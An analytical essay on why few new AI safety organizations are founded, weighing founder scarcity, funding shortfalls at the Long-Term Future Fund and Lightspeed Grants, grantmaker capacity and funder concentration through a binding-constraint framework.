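# Concentrated philanthropic funding as an explanation for the small number of new AI safety organizations

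## How new AI safety organizations get started and paid for

AI safety organizations try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some run experiments on AI models, for instance to test whether a model will deceive its users. Others write policy proposals or train new researchers. Large AI companies have their own safety teams, but many of the independent groups began as nonprofits, which in this field depend mainly on philanthropic grants. Few people start new AI safety organizations. A common explanation is that hardly anyone can both lead research and run an organization. A rival explanation is that the funders are the limit, because they have at times had too little money, employ too few people to assess proposals, or are too few themselves.

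*There should be more AI safety orgs* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2023) gave a best guess that AI safety had 2 to 20 times as many people who could do useful work as jobs for them. The low figure includes only people who could do something useful within a month of starting work, while the high figure also includes those who would need up to six months and a decent mentor. Hobbhahn had recently helped found Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception, and warned readers that this was a source of bias.

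Hobbhahn claimed no solid method for this estimate. He based it on his impressions of the applicants in Apollo's own hiring round, who could probably have staffed a handful of new organizations, and of the people whom the big labs and the training program MATS turned away, and on conversations with others who were hiring. The range spans a factor of ten, mostly because it depends on how strong a candidate must be to count. The estimate covers only potential employees, so there could still be a shortage of founders or almost anything else a new organization needs. It therefore gives us a reason to ask why there are so few new organizations, but doesn't favor any particular explanation.

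Hobbhahn offered several explanations for the small number of new AI safety organizations and did not choose between them. Funding had shrunk after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been large donors, went bankrupt in November 2022. Funders may have seen few projects that could use a lot of money well. People with both the entrepreneurial skill to build an organization and the technical skill to steer its research may be rare. Some earlier funding decisions had also made funders wary. OpenAI took a large early grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy and then became one of the main AI developers, while the research group Redwood Research grew fast and later scaled down. Hobbhahn also suspected a "stand-off" in which funders and founders each wait for the other to act first.

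Hobbhahn worried less about some other possible bottlenecks. Operations staff had looked like one before Apollo started, but they turned out to be easy enough to find. Hobbhahn thought that people develop research agendas and mentoring ability by doing the job, and that a new group could spend its first year replicating other people's work.

### Who pays, and at which step

The organization that pays for a grant is the funder. The person who investigates a proposal and recommends for or against it is a grantmaker. The main funders a founder might approach are these:

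- Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.
- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collects donations and makes small grants, mostly to individuals and early projects.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes mainly Jaan Tallinn's money, and temporary recommenders assess the applications.
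- Manifund runs a public platform where projects post requests and individual regrantors decide on their own what to support.
- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give and also runs funds of its own.
- Schmidt Sciences pays mostly for research at universities.

Apollo's own history shows a typical route through these funders, beginning with a personal grant. In July 2022 the LTFF gave Hobbhahn $30,103 for nine months of independent safety research alongside his PhD in Tübingen. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's page *Marius Hobbhahn*, written by the same grantmaking team, mentions his membership of a selective German scholarship program and his good record of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. That is about as much as a funder can know about most people at this stage, but the grant is small enough that a mistake costs little.

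When Apollo Research announced itself in May 2023, it had eight researchers and engineers and enough money to start work, but it was not yet a legal entity. The charity Rethink Priorities acted as its fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that hosts a new project, holds its money and helps with its administration. Apollo said it was $1.4 million short of its first-year budget and "heavily bottlenecked by funding", and that it had the management capacity to take on more people. A group asking for donations has an incentive to say this, but Apollo also made its hiring depend on the money, saying it would recruit once it had closed the gap.

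The seed grant came next, and it was the first grant large enough to let a new organization hire staff. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 for Apollo (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023), which was slightly more than the gap Apollo had announced and 51 times the personal stipend. Good Ventures lists the grant under the same title because it pays for grants that Open Philanthropy's grantmakers recommend. Apollo also sought extra money on Manifund in 2023, and its page there, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, puts the cost of one technical hire at $150,000 to $250,000 a year. At that rate, the seed grant covers six to ten such people for one year. SFF also supported Apollo that year.

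An organization with a one-year grant must win a renewal when the money runs out, and by then the grantmaker has a year of published work to judge. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a second grant to Apollo, of $2,178,700, which Longterm Wiki's *Grant* page dates to May 2024, eleven months after the first. An organization may spend general support as it sees fit, whereas an early grant often pays for one project.

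Some founders come straight from a company or an older nonprofit and skip the personal grant. Funders also sometimes publish requests for proposals, which describe the work they want to fund. Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, ran one that closed in April 2025 and offered everything from small grants for computing costs to "seed funding for new research organizations". Apollo's history is useful for showing the steps, but because Apollo succeeded, it is poor evidence of how many people drop out at each one.

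### What it means for an input to bind

A new organization needs a team able to run it, money for a seed grant, and a grantmaker with time to look at the proposal. Each of these inputs is a binding constraint if more of it, with the others unchanged, would increase the number of new organizations.

Suppose that in some year 20 teams are ready to start, funders have seed money for 30, and grantmakers have time to assess 15. Suppose also that every team they assess turns out to deserve its grant. The number of organizations that start is then the smallest of the three numbers:

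*N* = min(teams, seed grants available, assessments) = min(20, 30, 15) = 15.

| Change | Ready teams | Seed grants available | Assessments possible | Organizations started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Money doubles | 20 | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams double | 40 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| A little more grantmaker time | 20 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Grantmaker time doubles | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
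| Teams and grantmaker time both double | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

More money would not increase the number of new organizations here. More grantmaker time would, but only up to 20, because there are only 20 teams to fund. Someone who mistakenly spent the year recruiting founders would still end up with 15 organizations, but 25 teams would go unfunded instead of 5.

The idea of a binding constraint comes from development economics. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) is about which reform a poor country should attempt first when it has many problems and little political capital. In its model, each distortion in the economy has a multiplier, λ, which measures how much welfare would rise if the government reduced that distortion slightly, ignoring any effect on other distortions. The most binding constraint is the one with the largest λ. In the founding example, where λ counts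 additional organizations instead of welfare, it is 1 for an extra assessment and 0 for an extra seed grant or team.

"Leaving aside any effect on the others" omits a good deal. In their model, the full effect of a reform is the direct gain plus the knock-on effects on other distorted activities, which can be negative. They advise pursuing the largest direct gain partly because nobody can work out the knock-on effects in advance.

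The inputs to a new organization also depend on each other. Funders can use money to hire more grantmakers, although a new grantmaker needs months to become useful. Money can also increase the number of founders. The LTFF's stipend paid for part of the research record that Hobbhahn later used to raise a seed grant, and a researcher with a secure job is more likely to leave it after watching others get funded. Hobbhahn wanted funders to advertise a standard "starter package", at one point suggesting $250,000 to $500,000 for five people for six months. He thought a visible and fast offer would encourage people who were hesitating to come forward.

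Grantmakers can also recruit founders if they have the time. In passive grantmaking, staff assess the applications and renewals that come in. In active grantmaking, they decide what project should exist, recruit someone to lead it and then fund it. A shortage of founders may therefore be partly due to too few people looking for them. The number of teams considered ready also depends on money. A funder with less to spend raises its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant, so a team that would have been funded one year can be rejected the next.

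Over a few months, the three numbers in the example are more or less fixed, and one of them is the bottleneck. Over several years, funders can spend money to increase either of the other two. Two people can therefore disagree about the bottleneck because one is thinking about the next quarter and the other about the next five years.

### How to tell which input binds

Hausmann and his co-authors had to make their idea work with real data, and the tests they used carry over reasonably well.

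One way to test whether an input is scarce is to look at its price, because people should be willing to pay a lot for a scarce input. Brazil and El Salvador both saved and invested little in the 1990s, but Hausmann and colleagues noted that Brazil's real overnight interest rate was above 30 percent in 1998, while El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries in October 2001. Brazil was short of savings, and El Salvador had little use for more. Workers in both countries also had few years of schooling, but an extra year raised wages by an unusually large amount in Brazil and by less than the regional average in El Salvador. A small quantity is therefore weak evidence of a shortage, whether of schooling, grantmakers or founders.

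The price test is hard to apply to grants because they carry no interest rate. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) discusses a similar case. When banks ration credit or the law caps interest, the posted price means little, so the analyst has to estimate a "shadow price", which is what the input is worth to those who need it. The closest equivalent for seed money is the funding bar, which rises as money gets scarce. For grantmaker time, it is the wait for a decision and the number of proposals that get no serious reading. For founders, it is what funders will offer to recruit one.

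Another test is whether output rises when an input becomes more plentiful. Salvadorans abroad sent home much more money during the period, which was close to a natural experiment in adding savings to the economy. Domestic saving fell by almost the same amount, and total investment barely changed. Brazil's growth, by contrast, picked up whenever foreign money became easier to get. For AI safety, the test is whether more organizations appear after funders' budgets grow. The result can be hard to interpret because extra money may go into larger renewals for existing grantees, much as the remittances replaced domestic saving, and because founding takes time. Apollo took eleven months to get from a personal stipend to a seed grant, so a larger budget in one year may not lead to new organizations until the next.

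One of the four signals of a constraint that Santos and Hani adapt from *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) is that people try to get around it. A founder who finds grants too scarce or too slow can turn to investors. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may earn profits but commits to a public purpose, with an oversubscribed seed round from investors. When it announced its launch in 2023, it had said that any such move would depend partly on how much philanthropic money was available. Luthien, another AI safety group, gave up its nonprofit form in 2026 and complained that grant cycles "move slower than the market we're trying to shape".

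Apollo and Luthien might have chosen to be for-profit even with generous funders. Apollo said it did so because demand for its work was growing and it needed a larger scale than a nonprofit could easily reach. Luthien had joined a startup program that only takes for-profit companies.

The fourth signal is called "camels and hippos". Camels need less water than hippos, so an observer who sees only camels can guess that water is short. Similarly, a shortage of money should favor cheap organizations, such as small policy groups, over laboratories with large computing bills. A shortage of grantmaker time should favor founders whom grantmakers already know, because they take less work to assess. If founders are scarce, growth should come mostly from existing organizations adding teams.

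Rodrik (2013) acknowledges in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* that the method has limits. Every signal depends on the model behind it, and nobody can be certain of having found the right constraint. The method is useful because it forces people who recommend a remedy to say which shortage they are assuming and what evidence they have for it. Rodrik adds that binding constraints change over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until its weak institutions, which had mattered less when the country was poorer, helped bring on a banking crisis in 2002. Similarly, the main constraint on new AI safety organizations may be different in 2026 from what it was in 2023.

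### Four explanations

The founder explanation is that people who can both lead research and run an organization are so rare that extra money mostly goes unspent until one is found. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy made a similar claim in *lukeprog's quick takes* about right-of-center policy groups working on AI risk. He wrote that millions of dollars were available, but years of searching had turned up only a few opportunities good enough to fund.

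According to the money explanation, there were teams worth funding but, at least for a time, not enough money to fund them. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* grant report (2023) says the funding bar rose at the end of 2022 because less money was available.

According to the staffing explanation, funders had the money but employed too few grantmakers to examine new organizations, which take more work to judge than familiar grantees seeking renewals.

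The concentration explanation attributes the small number of new AI safety organizations to how few funders decide which projects get seed grants. With so few, a refusal, a blind spot or a change of strategy at one of them may be enough to stop a project that an additional funder would have backed.

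## The view that capable founders are what is missing

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance and policy grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, had described a shortage among right-of-center policy groups. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (December 1, 2025), he made a similar claim about most of the field. Coefficient Giving had funded dozens of projects over ten years, but he thought that most activities that could make advanced AI go better still had no significant project behind them. The main reason he gave was that Coefficient Giving and other funders "don't receive promising applications for most desirable activities".

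For example, he wanted projects to develop better model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI model should behave. He also wanted security software, such as routers that would help companies notice and block attempts to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. His other examples were technology for checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty, tools for spotting dangerous AI behavior in real-world use, and policy work in important countries that the field had neglected. In a footnote he conceded that people were already working on some of these gaps, though not at the scale or sophistication he thought necessary.

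A grantmaker in Muehlhauser's position sees a large share of the field's proposals. If he has money for treaty verification and nobody suitable asks for it, adding more will not help much. But Muehlhauser did not say how many applications came in, and "promising" leaves open whether nobody applied or his team turned applicants down.

He was also advertising for recruiters to headhunt founders, which he said his team had already done several times with great success. That means some people capable of starting an organization had not applied until a grantmaker approached them. He is therefore describing a shortage of applicants, and there may be more capable founders than the few who apply to him. In a footnote, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) also treats founders as a bottleneck that more grantmaker time can ease.

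Generous offers to founders are better evidence that founders are scarce than a list of gaps is, and Coefficient Giving made such offers in 2026. Its call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, described top talent as "the bottleneck to progress" and came with talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reported an initial $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, establish an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. A new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving received $160 million.

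A funder that pays this much this quickly probably finds such people hard to get. But these grants went to people with long records, so they are little evidence of how hard it is to find capable founders who are unknown. According to the same update, staff time was the main limit on Coefficient Giving's own growth.

### Why there might be few founders

Muehlhauser reported a shortage but did not explain it. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the research training program MATS, offered an explanation in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Kidd thinks the people most alert to catastrophic risk from AI tend to be skeptical, cautious and interested in theory, while those who win over investors, launch companies and ship rough first products tend not to be. He called the post "a lot of hot takes" with less support than he would have liked, and disclosed a conflict of interest as a founder himself.

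If Kidd is right about temperament, it could greatly reduce the number of capable founders. Suppose that of 1,000 people worried about AI, 100 have the judgment to steer research and 100 could run an organization. If the two abilities are unrelated, about 10 people have both. If they tend to exclude each other, only two or three people may have both. But two people can found an organization together, and then neither needs both abilities. In this example, at least 90 people with each ability lack the other, so the difficulty may be getting potential partners to meet.

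Kidd's other reason was that researchers often get more status than founders, along with better pay and better access to offices and advisers, so talented people have good reason to stay in research. Many of the successful founders he named, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, work in research-heavy roles, which he took as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige more than building organizations. One researcher disagreed in the comments, saying that founding an organization was already pretty high status, at least once it had some momentum. If Kidd is right, some potential founders are working as researchers and might switch for a better salary or a more secure grant.

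Another commenter thought that more people should start organizations but found Kidd's arguments weak. In an ordinary business, customers soon tell a founder if the product is useless. An AI safety nonprofit gets no such feedback, so its founder needs an independent understanding of the problem. The critic thought people develop this understanding by writing and publishing, or by working for some time under someone who has done so. The critic feared that young people who start organizations without it would end up selling loosely safety-related training environments to the big AI labs.

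Kidd replied that founders should test their ideas thoroughly but need not publish original research to do so. The two disagree about what makes a founder capable, so a funder that agrees with the critic will find few capable founders among the same applicants where Kidd would find many.

### What the MATS figures show

Kidd reports that mentor applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and fellow applications by 1.8, while "deployed research talent" was growing by only 1.25. An earlier version of the post gave 1.5 for mentors. If the later rates held for three years, mentor applications would rise nearly elevenfold and fellow applications nearly sixfold, but the number of working researchers would only roughly double.

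Kidd wanted the field to be able to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. At its current rate of 25% a year, it would grow about sixfold. Tenfold growth would require about 33% a year, and hundredfold growth about 78%, which is close to the growth rate of fellow applications. So if applicants were the only limit and their quality held up, the field could grow about a hundredfold.

The figures are good evidence that people are arriving faster than the field takes them on. It is much less clear that a shortage of founders is the reason. New organizations would create more places, but so would faster hiring at existing ones. Kidd's critic pointed out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind can hire a great many people. Kidd thought a great founder would still do more for the field by starting something new.

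The limit might also be supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field had published about hiring, cites John Teichman of MATS, who interviewed hiring managers and concluded that organizations have too few experienced researchers to mentor newcomers, so they hire only people who can work with little supervision. A new organization would not solve this, because it would need senior researchers of its own and would probably take some from existing groups. Doubling the number of founders could therefore leave the 1.25 almost unchanged.

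It is also unclear how many of the extra applicants could do the work. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and the share of mentors it accepted fell from 100 percent to 27 percent for the winter 2026 program. Kidd reported that the fellows' measured technical ability had risen throughout. The critic was sure that the typical participant had become worse, at least as a contributor to AI safety. A falling acceptance rate fits either view, because it could come from more good applicants or more weak ones.

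Data on how many people try to start organizations, and how many succeed, would be more useful than any of these. The closest figure comes from MATS's own report, cited in the review, that 10 percent of its alumni from before 2025 had founded AI safety organizations. That is a lot for a program that selects people for research. Several alumni may have founded the same organization, and some of the organizations may be tiny or already gone, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that almost no researchers are willing to try.

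Besides temperament and status, Kidd blamed grantmakers. He wrote that they had throttled the growth of young organizations, sometimes deliberately, because they thought rapid growth was risky. He accepted that limiting growth could be right in a particular case, but it also made people less confident that funders would support an ambitious project, and so less inclined to start one. To the extent that this happened, funders' decisions kept the 1.25 low and also reduced the number of founders, though someone who saw only the short list of applicants would blame the founders for both.

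### An incubator that turned the money down

Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that finds ideas for new charities and then trains and pairs people to start them, should know more than most about whether founders are scarce. When a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked how to get more AI safety organizations started, a member of its staff replied that the incubator had not stayed out of AI for lack of money. The staff member said that people had offered many times to fund an AI safety incubation program, but that Charity Entrepreneurship did not expect to work on AI however much funding was available. None of its staff considered AI the most important cause. Their reasons varied but were mostly something like doubt about how much anyone can know in this area.

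People sometimes cite this reply as evidence that money is not the constraint, and for this one incubator that is correct. But it is not evidence that founders are scarce. The staff member wondered why other incubators had not achieved more with the "substantial funding and unused talent" in AI safety, and pointed to the post-mortem of an earlier attempt. In this case, the field lacked an experienced incubator that wanted to do the work.

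### Money without projects, before 2023

The belief that money is easier to find than projects predates these posts. In 2015, Benjamin Todd argued that funding for effective altruism, the movement behind much of AI safety's philanthropic money, was growing faster than the number of people in it. He called the result a "funding overhang" and returned to it in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021). For a while he had wondered whether the number of people was catching up, because no new donor on the scale of Good Ventures had appeared. Then large investment gains gave donors more to give, and funding again outgrew the number of people.

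This kind of overhang compares donors' wealth with the number of people in a movement. It does not measure how much money a founder can get in a given month, which can be very different. For example, in spring 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund was asking for donations in *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (2021). It had 129 applications, had rejected 33 outright and expected to fund 20 to 30 of the rest. One reader was puzzled because they kept hearing that there was "plenty of money for AI safety".

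By June the fund was inviting applications at any time and asking the public for ideas on how to spend its money (*You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!*, 2021). In the second half of the year it asked larger funders for money so that it could pay for every grant above its bar, and it received two large grants, according to Asya Bergal in *Long Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations*. A manager who joined the fund in January 2022 told potential applicants that it was limited much more by the supply of great applications than by money. That was probably true by then, but less than a year earlier the fund had been trying to close a gap in its budget.

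The best evidence from this period comes from the FTX Future Fund (2022), which had a great deal of money and wanted to find out what that money could achieve. In February 2022 it published lists of projects it wanted and gave anyone three weeks to apply. It received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69 (4 percent), including 15 for work on AI. The fund had hoped to hear from people such as technology founders who had read about risks to humanity's future but had never worked on them. Few of them applied, and most of the interesting proposals came from people already working in these areas or involved in effective altruism. Fewer founders started new projects than the fund had hoped.

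Although a rich funder was inviting applications, the call is weaker support for the founder explanation than it looks. It mostly tested how many outsiders could produce a plan within three weeks, which is a much more demanding test than whether they could found an organization. One reader objected that three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job and no contacts in the field to work out a fundable plan. Another had followed FTX's chief executive on Twitter and still heard about the fund only in mid-April, after the deadline.

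The fund's reviewers also rated about 20 percent of the applications as worth fairly close consideration, and the fund accepted 18 percent of those. It therefore rejected about 280 of roughly 340 serious proposals. Many of the proposals had nothing to do with AI, and some came from existing organizations. Even so, the rejections do not show that capable founders are missing, because the fund's own reviewers took these proposals seriously.

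In its other experiment, which went better, the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and let them recommend grants to whomever they liked. By mid-June they had made 168 grants, worth about $31 million. The staff thought they would otherwise have missed most of these opportunities. Some of the money launched new projects, whose founders looked impressive on their past record, although the staff considered it too early to judge their new work. The fund found more of what it wanted through these well-connected people than through applications over the same months.

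### People a funder never hears from

Most of the case for a founder shortage comes from people who read applications or select candidates. They know who applied and who met their bar, but not who considered starting an organization and gave up before applying. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes one way potential founders could be lost before they apply. Incubators and funders want evidence that a founder is credible, which usually comes from a research fellowship. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and they select for research skill. Someone who would run an organization well but has no talent for research may drop out long before writing a proposal.

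The review covered about three years of published material and found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders, and no incubator that had published anything about a shortage of promising founders. Its author guessed that the field could use more founders, but thought it might equally have enough potential founders and too little support for them. The author had been involved in AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on a few people who publish a lot, particularly Kidd and the grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. These people also argue most publicly that founders are missing, so the review is a weak independent check on that claim.

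Muehlhauser receives no application from an experienced manager who gives up because every program requires a research record, or from one who would turn down a seed grant of any size. A different kind of first grant might attract the first manager but not the second, and a funder cannot tell from the applications it receives how many there are of each.

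## The view that money ran short, and the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund's shortage of money in 2023 is easy to measure, unlike the number of founders who never apply for funding. The fund's managers published their accounts, the scores applications needed to be funded, and disguised descriptions of grants they could not afford. It is harder to tell whether the shortage left the field with fewer organizations.

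### How the fund ran short

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve it if the average meets a threshold. In August 2023 the fund told donors that this threshold had been 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023, and had risen to 2.9 by August. The first increase followed the collapse of FTX. The fund estimated in its April 2023 report that 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would not have met the threshold after that increase.

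Meanwhile, applications to the fund rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. On July 3, 2023, the fund had $992,870.53 in reserve, about as much as it had spent each month that spring. The managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that had met their standard for funding.

Open Philanthropy was also replacing its fixed grants to the fund with a six-month match, under which it would add $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Both sides wanted the fund to be more independent, and the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, was to step down. The April 2023 report puts Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's 2022 money at about 45 percent. The fund's appeal to donors, which fund manager Linch Zhang wrote with Caleb Parikh (Linch 2023), puts it at 40 percent.

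The appeal included a budget for the next six months:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants, at $1 million a month | $6.0 million |
| Share of running costs | $0.2 million |
| **Total needed** | **$6.2 million** |
| Donations expected without an appeal | $0.7 million |
| Open Philanthropy's match on those donations | $1.4 million |
| **Total expected** | **$2.1 million** |
| **Gap** | **$4.1 million** |

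Open Philanthropy's match covered only the first $1.75 million of donations. The fund already expected $0.7 million, so another $1.05 million could be matched, which would bring in $2.1 million from Open Philanthropy. That left about $0.95 million to raise without a match, so the managers asked donors for about $2 million more than they expected to get.

The gap seems to have come mainly from a fall in other donations, not from Open Philanthropy's switch to matching. The fund took in $7.4 million in 2022. If 40 percent of that came from Open Philanthropy, it gave about $1.5 million per half-year and everyone else gave about $2.2 million. For the six months of the appeal, the managers expected $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly the same as before, and $0.7 million from everyone else, a fall of two thirds. Zhang and Parikh blamed the FTX crash and a bad year for technology stocks and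 cryptocurrency. The fund had also granted more in 2022 than it received.

Parikh's estimate of $0.7 million was a simple extrapolation from past donations and may have been too pessimistic. Zhang thought donors might give $1 million to $2 million at the end of the year if they knew how much the fund needed.

### What a dollar was worth in September

A donor who read the appeal asked how much more the fund would need later to make up for not having the money now, which is close to asking for an interest rate. Parikh guessed that $100 now was worth as much as $140 in three months or $350 in six. The six-month figure mostly reflects the end of the match, after which it would take $300 to replace a matched $100. The three-month figure is more informative, since 40 percent in a quarter is far above even Brazil's interest rate in 1998.

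Parikh called these numbers a gut impression, and Zhang was not sure they were right. A commenter found them implausible, arguing that if money was worth that much more now, the fund could pay half of each grant immediately and the rest once the year-end donations arrived. Zhang replied that researchers on three-month contracts would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and that the fund could not plan around money nobody had promised. Still, the managers were describing a temporary shortage of cash, and they expected larger donors to step in later that year.

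On September 13, about two weeks after the appeal, Linch Zhang reported that the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. Zhang now considered the fund "no longer very funding constrained" for the six months in question, although it could still make good grants with more money. It could spend about $550,000 a month, against a target of $1 million. By December 21, donors had filled the match.

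The fund's spending never reached its target, however. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants over those eleven months, about $490,000 a month. Its funding bar peaked around September 2023 and returned to its early-2023 level by the following spring. The managers approved 19.3 percent of applications, compared with 37.4 percent over the previous sixteen months. At the earlier rate, they would have approved about 309 of the 825 applications instead of 159. About a year after the appeal, Zhang wrote on Manifund that the fund still could not afford many applications it expected to have a very high impact.

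So the emergency lasted a few months, but the fund was short of money for much longer.

### Wentworth's claim and the Lightspeed round

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had received $180,000 from the fund, wrote in July 2023 that alignment grantmaking was now mostly limited by money. For years, grantmakers had told him that they could fund everyone they found promising with money left over. He thought this had reversed within the previous month or two. Wentworth was not a grantmaker and was mostly relaying conversations, and he did not know whether the change would last. One commenter had heard from Open Philanthropy staff that they lacked grantmakers, while another pointed out that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for grants because less money was available.

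People outside the funders had found it hard to learn any of this. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* describes how its author spent about six months trying to decide between doing research and earning money to donate. Nobody the author asked said the field was short of money. The author started a project expecting to get a grant, but the grant fell through. A would-be founder with the same information could easily have made the same mistake and also had employees to pay.

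Wentworth's main example was Lightspeed Grants, a fast funding round that opened in June 2023 with a budget of $5 million, mostly from Jaan Tallinn. It accepted requests from $5,000 to $5 million. It received about 600 applications for roughly $150 million in total, or $350 million if every applicant got the most they had asked for. One evaluator wrote in a comment on the *Plea* that they had found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the bar they had used in earlier rounds elsewhere, and that with more time they might have found another $5 million to $10 million. Lightspeed eventually recommended $9.62 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which announced the awards together with its own.

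The $150 million overstates the shortage, because this evaluator would have rejected almost 90 percent of it even with unlimited money. But Lightspeed could fund only half to two thirds of what the evaluator judged good enough. The unfunded $5 million to $10 million would have covered three to six seed grants the size of Apollo's.

Some of it might have gone to new organizations. Lightspeed recommended $277,169 for Apollo itself, $401,627 for Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to the public and policymakers, and $493,000 for Orthogonal, a young alignment group. But most of its awards were for less than $100,000, and many went to individuals. We can't tell from the list of winners how many founders it turned down. Some applicants also got money elsewhere. Lightspeed recommended only $29,400 for Timaeus, another young research group, but the Survival and Flourishing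 Fund's own round recommended $426,000. Adding up what each funder could not afford would therefore count some projects that went ahead anyway.

### What the fund could not afford

There is better evidence about who missed out on money from the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund published three sets of fictionalized grants to show donors what more money would buy. For the first set, in August 2023, Parikh ranked six months of real applications by score and grouped them by how much money the fund would need to reach them. Parikh and Zhang picked some from each group at random, and Zhang altered and blended them to protect the applicants. The second set, in November 2023, described the most promising applications the fund had recently turned down. The third, about a year later, described grants the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected.

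| Set | Examples | For one person | Team, event, training or research costs | Existing organization | New organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| November 2023 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About a year later | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

None of the 39 examples is a new organization. The closest is a $50,000 fellowship for a consultant advising a US think tank on a new division for existential risk. Only one example is an existing organization, a group building an AI safety community in Southeast Asia. The more typical examples are $50,000 for an experienced software engineer to spend six months moving into AI safety, $100,000 for a student to finish a PhD, and $7,000 for a recent graduate to write a paper on how AI models learn social norms.

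Seven of the August examples were grants the fund could have made with only $1 million, so they were not really at risk. The other 32 were near the funding bar or below it. If a tenth of such applications had come from new organizations, a random sample of 32 would include none of them only about 3 percent of the time. The managers did not choose all the examples at random, so this is only a rough guide, but new organizations were probably a small part of what the fund could not afford.

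Its actual grants support this. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund approved about 330 grants, and at least four were for starting an AI safety organization:

- $195,000 for Leap Laboratories, which works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models
- $98,000 for Palisade Research
- $234,121 to try out a London organization meant to produce many more AI safety researchers
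- $33,762 to help Stuart Armstrong set up an alignment research company

If the fund had kept its old acceptance rate until March 2024, it would have approved about 150 more grants. At a rate of four in 330, about two of those would have gone to new organizations. The true number could be higher, since some applicants kept their grants private, or lower, since the extra grants would have gone to lower-ranked applications.

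Zhang said much the same in a comment in late 2023. Even if donations doubled, Zhang expected the fund to support more independent researchers and its existing grantees before most new organizations. Zhang was speaking personally, and the fund was then looking for a new chair, who might have changed its priorities. But if a funder would spend most of its extra money on researchers, its shortage of money cannot directly have stopped many organizations.

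This is limited evidence about the rest of the field, because the fund specialized in grants below $300,000. A founder who needed a seed grant like Apollo's would probably have applied to Open Philanthropy or to Tallinn's grant rounds instead. Founders who don't appear among the fund's near-misses may have been waiting for an answer from another funder.

### Small grants that come before founding

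A good reply to this is that founders need small grants before they are ready to found anything. EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund's parent organization, argued in 2026 that larger grants to established organizations depend on the small grants that got those organizations started. On this view, whether a pilot project happens often depends on a first $25,000, and more people will try to found something if trying costs them less. EA Funds was raising money for a fund that makes such grants, so it had a reason to argue this, but the Long-Term Future Fund's records contain several cases that fit the argument.

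One is Marius Hobbhahn. The fund's grant table dates the decision on his $30,103 research grant to February 2022, though a later page lists it under July. If the February date is right, the decision came sixteen months before Apollo Research received its seed grant. In May 2022 the fund also approved $50,000 for Hobbhahn to pilot a program that encouraged promising people to move into AI safety sooner. The pilot gave him some practice at running a project as well as doing research.

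The fund also supported MATS, then called SERI MATS. In February 2022 it approved $3,600 for a mentorship program with the researcher Evan Hubinger, which looks like an early version of MATS. In June 2022 it approved $316,000 for an eight-week program with seven mentors, including Hubinger. By the April 2023 report, MATS was an organization in its own right, with 15 mentors, and was also producing founders. Jessica Rumbelow found strange "anomalous tokens" in language models while at MATS, and mostly because of that work, the fund gave her $195,000 in March 2023 to start Leap Laboratories.

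The 2023 shortage affected this same group. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wrote in the appeal that many MATS participants were asking for money to continue their research. He said their applications were urgent and better than usual, and that many would probably go unfunded. A tenth of earlier MATS alumni had become founders, so if the fund had turned away 50 applicants and all 50 had left the field, the loss might eventually have been about five organizations. The actual loss must have been smaller, because many would have found another grant or a job, and some of those jobs would have taught them more about running an organization than a year of research alone.

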